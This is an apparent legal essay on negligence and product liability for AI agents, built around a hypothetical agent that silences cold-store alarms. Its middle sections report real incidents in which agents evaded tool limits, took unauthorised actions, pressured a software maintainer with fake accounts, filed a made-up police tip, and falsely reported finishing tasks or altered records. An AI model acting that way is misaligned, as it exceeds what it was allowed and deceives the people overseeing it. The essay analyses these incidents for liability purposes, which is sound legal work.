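Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, p₀ is the chance of the loss without the precaution and p₁ is the chance with it. (Hand wrote simply B < PL. The longer version counts only the risk that the precaution removes.)

Suppose Millgate could have blocked the agent's access to the cold store's power and alarms for $40,000 a year. Suppose also that this would have cut the yearly chance of losing Ashby's $2 million of medicines from 4% to 1%. The safeguard would then have reduced the expected loss from $80,000 a year to $20,000. Because it would have prevented $60,000 of expected loss for $40,000, Millgate was careless to leave it out. A second safeguard at the same price that removed the remaining 1% chance would prevent only $20,000 of expected loss, so Millgate could reasonably do without it.

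Millgate's lawyers would dispute the 4% estimate. At $40,000, the safeguard is required only if it lowers the yearly chance of harm by more than two percentage points. If a reasonable landlord would have put the whole risk at 1%, the safeguard could not have lowered it by that much, and Millgate did not have to buy it.

Corvane would have more trouble making that argument, because a developer can fix its software for every customer with a single change. Suppose a one-off change costing $40,000 would stop the agent from silencing alarms in 200 similar buildings. Even counting only the first year's benefit, Corvane would be required to make the change if it lowered the risk in each building by more than 0.01 percentage points.

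Juries rarely make such calculations, and nobody can reliably quantify many of the risks. But the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists the same factors for courts to weigh: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

### Which harms a careless defendant pays for

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later it caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways, but the trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. In *Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), the Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire, because a defendant must have been able to foresee harm of the kind that occurred.

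The defendant need not have foreseen how the harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because a careful person would have foreseen that leaving lamps near children could cause burns. It did not matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have predicted.

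Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In the standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. A broken toe is not part of that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

Under all these authorities, the kind of harm in the cold store is easy to foresee. Medicines spoil when a refrigerator loses power, and Millgate had given software control of the power. Silencing the alarms was only the manner in which the harm occurred.

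How much care Millgate owed depends much more on what it should have known about AI agents. A landlord who reasonably believes that an alarm will bring someone within minutes may also reasonably think the yearly risk is tiny. The risk is as high as 4% only if the alarm is unreliable, and this one was because the agent could silence it.

The same fire in Sydney led to a second case with the opposite result. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the owners of two damaged ships brought different evidence, and the Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so even a small risk was enough for liability. In the first case, the wharf's owners had little reason to argue that a fire was foreseeable, because their own men had carried on welding above the oil. Millgate would have a similar difficulty if it sued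 Corvane, because arguing that the danger was obvious would make Millgate look careless for having installed the agent.

### Could the agent's own choice excuse its developer?

Defendants sometimes admit carelessness but argue that another event intervened before the harm. If that event relieves them of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway's tank car spilled petrol in Louisville and a man named Duerr ignited it with a match. The Kentucky court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had done it on purpose.

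A superseding cause has to be independent of what the defendant did, and the agent's choice to silence the alarms was not, because Corvane had trained the system that made it. Corvane might compare the agent to Duerr, since it acted deliberately, at least in the behavioural sense, and no one at Corvane told it to. But its choice resembles the operation of a machine more than a stranger lighting a match.

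Even a person's deliberate act does not always excuse a defendant who should have guarded against it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were camping on an island in Poole Harbour. After the three officers supervising them went to bed, the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the boys had acted deliberately, because this was likely to happen if nobody watched them. Similar reasoning could apply to a developer that fails to guard against an AI agent leaving its sandbox, if that was likely to happen without supervision.

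AB 316, the California statute that LASST cites against OpenAI, also blocks this argument. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the statute as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. In California, Corvane therefore could not defend itself by saying that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act as it did.

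A person's choice might still be a superseding cause. If Corvane had supplied the agent with a lock on its alarm controls, and Millgate's staff had removed it despite a clear warning, Corvane could reasonably argue that Millgate alone was responsible for the loss.

### How closely to describe the harm

Foreseeability depends heavily on how a lawyer describes what happened. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that this agent would put this cold store's alarm into maintenance mode on a particular night, but everyone could have foreseen that software might do some damage. Judges have no formula for choosing between these descriptions, and they have sometimes chosen narrow ones. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover slipped into a bath of very hot molten chemical. Workers knew that a splash could burn them. But a minute or two later an unknown chemical reaction threw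 the liquid out and burned a man nearby, and the Court of Appeal held that this was a different danger from splashing. That distinction is hard to reconcile with treating an explosion as the same kind of danger as an ordinary lamp fire.

Section 29 suggests a sensible level of detail for the description. If liability covers the risks that made the conduct careless, the description should be about as detailed as the one a careful person would have used when deciding on precautions. "Software can do damage" is too vague to lead to any precaution. A landlord who knows that "agents bypass restrictions that block their task" has reason not to rely on an alarm that the agent can silence, and a developer who knows this has reason to test for such bypassing.

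How easily a developer could reach that description depends on how the harm came about. If Corvane scored its agent only on the electricity bill, a careful engineer could notice the omission by reading the scoring rule. A mislearned target is harder to spot. If the agent had learned to avoid alarms instead of warm stores, Corvane could have discovered the mistake only by testing the agent where it could silence an alarm. But researchers have described this type of failure since at least 2022, when Shah and colleagues published examples, so Corvane could not claim that nobody had thought of it. When an agent uses harmful means to reach a legitimate target, foreseeability depends largely on whether developers and deployers had reason to expect agents to get round restrictions.

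### The record of agents getting round restrictions

By the end of 2026 they had plenty of reason. The closest published parallel to the cold store comes from an experiment early that year, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI assistants that had email accounts, chat, files and control of their own virtual machines. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from the experiment. In one, an agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client altogether and did not properly check whether the secret was gone.

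Since the researchers were looking for failures, their cases show that these failures happen but not how often. The agents also acted less independently than their design allowed. They mostly waited for human instructions, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Developers' own figures give some idea of how often models circumvent restrictions or take destructive actions. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its individual responses. In coding tests where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, it took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

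Corvane could not cite the figure of fewer than one response in 10,000 as evidence that the risk was too small to consider, because agents respond so often. An agent that made one decision every five minutes would make about 105,000 a year, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about ten circumventions a year in a single building. That rate is a ceiling and comes from other kinds of work, and most circumventions presumably do no harm, but even a tenth of it would mean about one circumvention a year.

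The rates in cybersecurity tests are far higher. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the total for Anthropic and OpenAI agents together at 19 actions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though the attempt did no real-world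 harm.

AISI's researchers then reran the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly, which makes it harder for a developer to dismiss such behaviour as a quirk of one competitor's product.

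In September, Anthropic reported results from its own reconstruction of the incident in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. In the reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for the real world.

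Corvane's best answer is that an agent that manages buildings is not a hacking tool. Anthropic itself thinks the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. But similar, milder behaviour has occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that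 the form was a police tip that Claude had made up.

Anthropic called the real-world impact of these cases minimal and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier. But how ordinary they are matters more for foreseeability than how severe they are. A model that uses a link shortener to get past a limit on its web tool acts similarly to an agent that silences an alarm to keep a refrigerator off.

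By October 2026 at the latest, a reasonable developer of agents would have expected some of them to get round restrictions that blocked their tasks. It would be harsh to expect the same foresight from every landlord. Millgate manages property and can't be expected to read system cards, though a court might expect it to ask its supplier what the agent does when an alarm goes off.

### Does autonomy defeat foreseeability?

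Many legal scholars doubt that foreseeability works as a test for such systems. The worry is usually called the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Krook (2026) sets out the argument for today's agents in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. On this argument, the agent cannot be responsible because it is not a legal person, and neither the developer nor the user who instructed it can be responsible because neither can predict what it will do.

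Mukherjee and Chang (2026) similarly argue in *Operational Agency* that autonomy protects against liability by obscuring the foreseeability and intent on which liability depends. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents to collect material, and they copy huge amounts of copyrighted work. The user's request was too general to make the user liable, and the agents can't be sued.

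These arguments are weaker in negligence than elsewhere in the law. Krook is mainly concerned with crime, and Mukherjee and Chang's example concerns copyright, where liability may depend on a deliberate act of copying or on specific knowledge. A negligence claimant does not have to prove either. Krook also mentions misalignment, errors and malicious third-party instructions as reasons an agent may depart from what its user asked. Someone who can list the ways agents go wrong has foreseen them in as much detail as *Hughes* requires.

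Yao makes the objection more carefully. A developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If courts nonetheless find the harm foreseeable, Yao argues, proximate cause (the American term for the limit on which harms a defendant is liable for) becomes a fiction applied after the event. Anat Lior, whom Yao cites, replies that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when individual ones are not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the developer, the deployer and the user.

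One of Yao's own examples favours Lior. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Although nobody would have predicted the sponsorship, anyone who lets an agent negotiate for something expensive can predict that it may promise to pay, and the obvious precaution is to make it ask before it does.

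Lior's answer can go too far. If knowing that "AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal" were enough to make a harm foreseeable, developers would be liable for any harm their systems caused, and negligence would become strict liability without anyone having decided that it should. The claimant should still have to identify a precaution that the known danger warranted and that would probably have prevented the loss.

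Hindsight can also distort judgments of foreseeability. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of people who judged a flood precaution in advance thought a city should take it. Among people who knew the flood had happened, 57% thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Jurors who have seen photographs of spoiled medicines may likewise find the risk of a silenced alarm more obvious than it was.

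In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, have prompted alarm and hasty legislation even though general rules of tort and contract were already adequate. This seems mostly right for foreseeability. The rule in *Hughes* works for trained agents because it does not require anyone to predict the mechanism. But Yao is right that the rule gives little help in dividing a loss between Corvane and Millgate. Juries can apportion fault, as they already do after multi-car crashes, but they need to know who decided what.

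Yao therefore suggests that courts reconstruct events from logs of what the user and the agent did. In the cold store, a log might show whether the agent ever asked Millgate for permission to touch the alarms, which would be useful evidence if the log is accurate. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and in simulated deployments Anthropic has found agents that altered records and hid a change to code. A careful developer would keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

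Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's features as evidence about the people behind it, with its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. This would change little in a negligence case, since a claimant would already point to missing safeguards as evidence of carelessness. Their other article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), goes further, proposing to replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault schemes. Such schemes may be a good idea for other reasons, but the claim that it is impossible to foresee what agents do is a weak argument for them.

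### When test results show what a developer knew

Courts judge a defendant by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a contaminated spinal anaesthetic had paralysed two patients in 1947. The anaesthetist had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had probably seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody then knew that this could happen, so the patients lost. A hospital that did the same thing after the danger became known would have been liable. Each published report of an AI agent getting round a restriction therefore helps claimants harmed after its publication, but not those harmed earlier.

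A developer's private results can count against it sooner. Under the Restatement (Third), a court considers any knowledge the defendant had beyond what most people have. Claimants can usually obtain relevant internal documents before trial and use them to show that the defendant had notice of a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a thirteen-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. A California appeals court relied on those tests when it upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

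Anthropic has published material of this kind about itself. In September it revised its July view that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. It concluded that they had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and recklessness, by pursuing the task when this could do harm. It added that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. One card described Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. Anthropic also wrote that its tests before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

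A claimant's lawyer would quote the passage about the earlier system cards, and Anthropic's lawyer would quote the one about the tests. The claimant has the stronger argument about which harms count, because under *Hughes* only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not its severity. But the defence has a valid argument about how much care was due. Severity is part of the Hand formula, and a company that has seen only mild misbehaviour can reasonably spend less on preventing it than one that has seen a serious attack.

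That point matters less when the precautions were easy to take. Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the test machines had been offline, as it had intended. Checking the connection would have taken little effort. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

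Safeguards that companies add after an incident are harder to use as evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects an agent trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use such improvements to prove negligence, but may use them to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

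If Corvane's engineers had watched the agent silence alarms in testing and told nobody, Corvane would have serious difficulty denying that the harm was foreseeable, while Millgate could fairly say it had no way of knowing. If Corvane had put the result in its manual, Millgate would have to explain why it connected the agent to the alarms anyway. If Corvane had never run the test, it could not rely on its ignorance alone, because the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have found out.

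## Is a product defective if it pursues the wrong goal?

Ashby may be able to recover its $2 million without proving what a reasonable developer would have found out, because product liability depends on the condition of the agent that Corvane sold. Courts and legislatures have so far treated AI systems as objects. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that when an object does harm, courts usually trace the harm back to a person or company, and that product liability is one way of doing so.

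In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a Californian was shaping wood on a power tool his wife had given him when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The screws holding parts of the machine together were too weak for its normal vibration. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove the manufacturer had been careless. It reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because the people who get hurt cannot protect themselves.

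Nobody wanted that injury, so it was an accident in the everyday sense, and the manufacturer still had to pay. In a claim over the cold store, the parties would argue about whether the agent was defective, since they would have little reason to argue about whether the loss was an accident. Defectiveness is harder to decide for a trained agent in which nothing broke than for a lathe that came loose because its screws were weak.

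### What American courts count as a defect

Most American courts recognise manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The maker has failed to warn if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them made the product not reasonably safe.

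Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. In a design-defect case, the court weighs the product's risks against its usefulness and the cost of an alternative design. This risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula for negligence, and a manufacturer that chose its design carefully will often pass it.

Some states use the older consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California accepts either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an overturning loader, the state's Supreme Court added that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience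 how safe the product should be.

Few people have everyday experience of agents that run buildings, but most have experience of refrigerators and alarms. Ashby's lawyers would therefore call the product a cooling control, and Corvane's would call it a machine-learning system.

### Applying the tests to the cold store

If Corvane scored its agent only on the size of the electricity bill, the target itself was harmful and Ashby has a fairly simple design claim. The scoring rule would prove that Corvane left out store temperature, and the alternative design is a rule that also penalises warm stores. A manufacturing claim would fail, because the agent is what Corvane set out to build.

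A wrongly learned goal is harder to classify. Corvane meant to build an agent that kept medicines cold, but training produced one that avoided alarms. In *Barker*, the court said a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other supposedly identical units. Ashby could argue that this agent differed from the intended result. If a court agreed, Ashby would not have to propose a better design, and Corvane's care in training would be no defence. The argument is stronger because chance partly determines the result of training, just as it partly determines which bottle on a production line has a crack.

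Corvane would answer, probably successfully, that every copy of its agent is identical and that no manufacturer intends the result when a design fails. A carmaker whose car rolls over too easily also meant it to stay upright. If a product had a manufacturing defect whenever it fell short of its maker's intentions, every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect, and courts would not need the risk-utility test. A developer chooses the training method, the scoring rule and the buildings used in training, and these look like design decisions. Ashby's argument would be stronger if Corvane had written a measurable specification, such as a maximum temperature for every store, and then shipped a version that failed it.

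If a court treats the mislearned target as a question of design, proof could be expensive. Ashby's experts would need access to the model to show what the agent had learned, and would have to test it in buildings where it could stop an alarm without cooling the store. They might also have to retrain it to show that better training would have helped, and the new version could go wrong in some other way.

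But the alternative design can keep the same objective. Ashby could propose the same agent without access to the alarm controls. That agent would still have learned to avoid alarms, but it could not have silenced them, so someone would have come to switch the store back on.

A defect is hardest to prove when the product needs the dangerous ability for its ordinary work. A building agent may have to put alarms into maintenance mode while an engineer services a refrigerator, so Corvane could say that removing the agent's control over the alarms would make it much less useful. This difficulty often arises when an agent uses harmful means, because customers buy agents partly for their persistence in getting past obstacles. An instruction not to touch the alarms would be an unreliable alternative, as the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues showed. Ashby's best proposal would be a lock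 that opens only when a person approves. It would take Millgate's staff a few minutes whenever an engineer came, and it would work regardless of what the agent had learned.

A warning claim is easier to state. If Corvane knew or should have known that its agent could silence alarms, it should have told Millgate. Ashby would still have to show that Millgate would have acted on the warning. A warning also would not necessarily protect Corvane from a design claim, because under the Restatement a maker generally cannot rely on a warning when it could reasonably have designed the danger out.

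A federal jury in Florida considered both kinds of claim in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran through a T-junction and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides. Her family argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which would not have required changing how the system drove. The judge rejected a manufacturing claim before trial. In August 2025 the jury found a design defect and a failure to warn, and assigned Tesla a third of the blame. Tesla owed about $243 million, most of it punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

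### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and stopped again with her still underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

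The taxi was following its program. After some kinds of collision, Cruise's cars were supposed to get out of traffic and stop somewhere safer, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a camera on the taxi still showed her legs. If the crash had been a side impact, pulling over would have been sensible.

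The software misread the situation, and the design allowed the car to move before anything had confirmed that the road beneath it was clear. The car's goal was neither harmful nor mislearned, and Cruise had approved the means of pursuing it. The cold store case differs because the agent there may have read the alarm correctly.

The woman would have had no obvious manufacturing claim, because the whole fleet used the flawed software. Her design claim would have been strong. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. A better design was also available. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. She could have used that change as evidence in a California court, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International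 Harvester* (1974) that the rule against citing later safety improvements does not apply to strict product liability.

Cruise's design should be compared with a car that pulls over unless it may have hit a person. That car would lose very little of the benefit of pulling over. Cruise could have argued that pulling over was usually valuable, since city officials had complained for months about driverless cars that stopped in the road and blocked fire engines. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

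No court ruled on any of this, because Cruise settled with the woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. If she had gone to trial, she would have depended heavily on Cruise's own video and logs. The company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a crash report that left out the dragging.

### Is software a product?

Cruise's software was part of a car, which is plainly a product. If Corvane supplies its agent over the internet, it might argue that it sold no product. The Restatement mainly defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", a definition that Mukherjee and Chang cite as a poor fit for partly autonomous systems. Some other things, such as electricity, also count when people distribute and use them in a way similar enough to tangible property.

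American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, but suggested that software might be different if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. That description fits an AI system that has learned the wrong goal fairly well. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to help decide whom to release before trial was not a product under state law, partly because nobody had distributed it commercially.

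The best-known ruling on an AI product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims based on defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims based on the ideas or expression within it.

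That ruling came before the parties had presented evidence, and it does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

The distinction between an app and the expression within it would help Ashby more than it helped Garcia. Garcia alleged harm that came largely through a chatbot's words, which the company said were protected speech. Switching off a refrigerator is not speech, so an agent that does it is more like a faulty thermostat than a book with dangerous content.

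Judges have also disagreed about whether product liability applies to social media. In litigation about harm to young users, a federal judge in California decided in 2023 to consider each feature of the apps separately. That year a state judge in Los Angeles rejected the product liability claims but let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent. Claimants with good evidence of carelessness may therefore not need to show that the software is a product. That question matters more to someone like Ashby if Corvane was careful.

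### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the point for the EU by including software in its definition of a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Under recital 13, part of the explanatory text before the articles, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

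However, Ashby could not claim under the directive. Only natural persons can, and the directive excludes "property used exclusively for professional purposes", such as a company's stock of medicines. A patient who fell ill after taking one of the spoiled medicines could claim.

The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, could not recover the cost under the directive. People and companies can still seek compensation for financial losses under national contract and fault rules.

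For a patient who can claim, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive, the patient does not have to propose an alternative design. Warnings protect the manufacturer less than they might in America, because under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

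The court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council explain that people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

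So Corvane could not escape liability merely because its agent behaved unexpectedly. But Recital 32 can only help courts interpret the articles, not create rules, and this passage follows a sentence about products that learn after they reach the market, whereas Corvane's agent learned its target before Millgate bought it. A court would probably treat the two cases alike, since what the public may expect of a cold store does not depend on when the software learned the wrong target.

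If a product keeps learning after it is sold, the date of sale gives the manufacturer less protection. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates and machine-learning algorithms. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Under recital 40, an update or continued learning that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. A major update in 2027 could therefore bring an agent sold in 2025 under the new rules.

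### Proving the defect in Europe

The patient would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, which for Corvane would include training and test records. The court would presume that the agent was defective if Corvane withheld these records, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

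Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Corvane could argue that nothing in its agent malfunctioned, since the agent pursued its learned objective competently. This argument is weak because the directive defines safety by what the public is entitled to expect. Most people would say a system controlling a medicine refrigerator has malfunctioned if it lets the medicines get warm and silences the alarm.

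Another presumption may matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant can show the difficulty without explaining an AI system's inner workings. The patient would not have to prove whether the agent had learned to avoid alarms or whether Corvane had forgotten to penalise warm stores. Corvane, which holds the records, would bear the burden of rebutting any of these presumptions.

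### The state-of-knowledge defence

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence might seem well suited to cases where a system has learned the wrong goal.

Recital 52 narrows the defence by setting the standard at the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, which the EU's Court of Justice considered in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). An adviser to the court said that a European manufacturer could not be expected to know the findings of a researcher in Manchuria who published only in a local Chinese-language journal. Most research on mislearned targets is in English and free to read online, but a rival developer's unpublished test results would be closer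 to the Manchurian example.

Corvane might accept that researchers had described mislearned targets in general, but argue that nobody could have known this agent had one. The High Court in England rejected a similar argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The court held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle.

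In those cases only some bags were infected, whereas every copy of Corvane's agent has the same flaw. That makes the flaw easier to discover, because testing one copy in a building where it could silence the alarms would probably have revealed it. On these facts the defence should fail, whether "the defect" means mislearned targets in general or this agent's target in particular.

The defence would be more likely to succeed if nobody had described this kind of failure, or if no available test could reproduce the conditions in which it appeared. Even then, the manufacturer might have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the manufacturer controlled the product. If the manufacturer still updates the agent, a paper describing the failure a year after the sale could defeat the defence.

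### Harm the directive leaves out

The directive would do little for Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals and Hugging Face is a company. Most of the activity in the break-in also came from a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, where "put into service" means used commercially in the EU for the first time.

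*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents during testing have intensified the European debate about responsibility. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. By October 2026 EU lawmakers disagreed about whether to bring such rules back. A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The new product liability directive already provides a claim for a defective charger, or for a defective agent that injures a customer. The unresolved cases include companies' losses and harm that systems do before they are sold.

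### How member states have implemented it

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly visible progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its act, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

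If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind states, not private parties. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for its delay.

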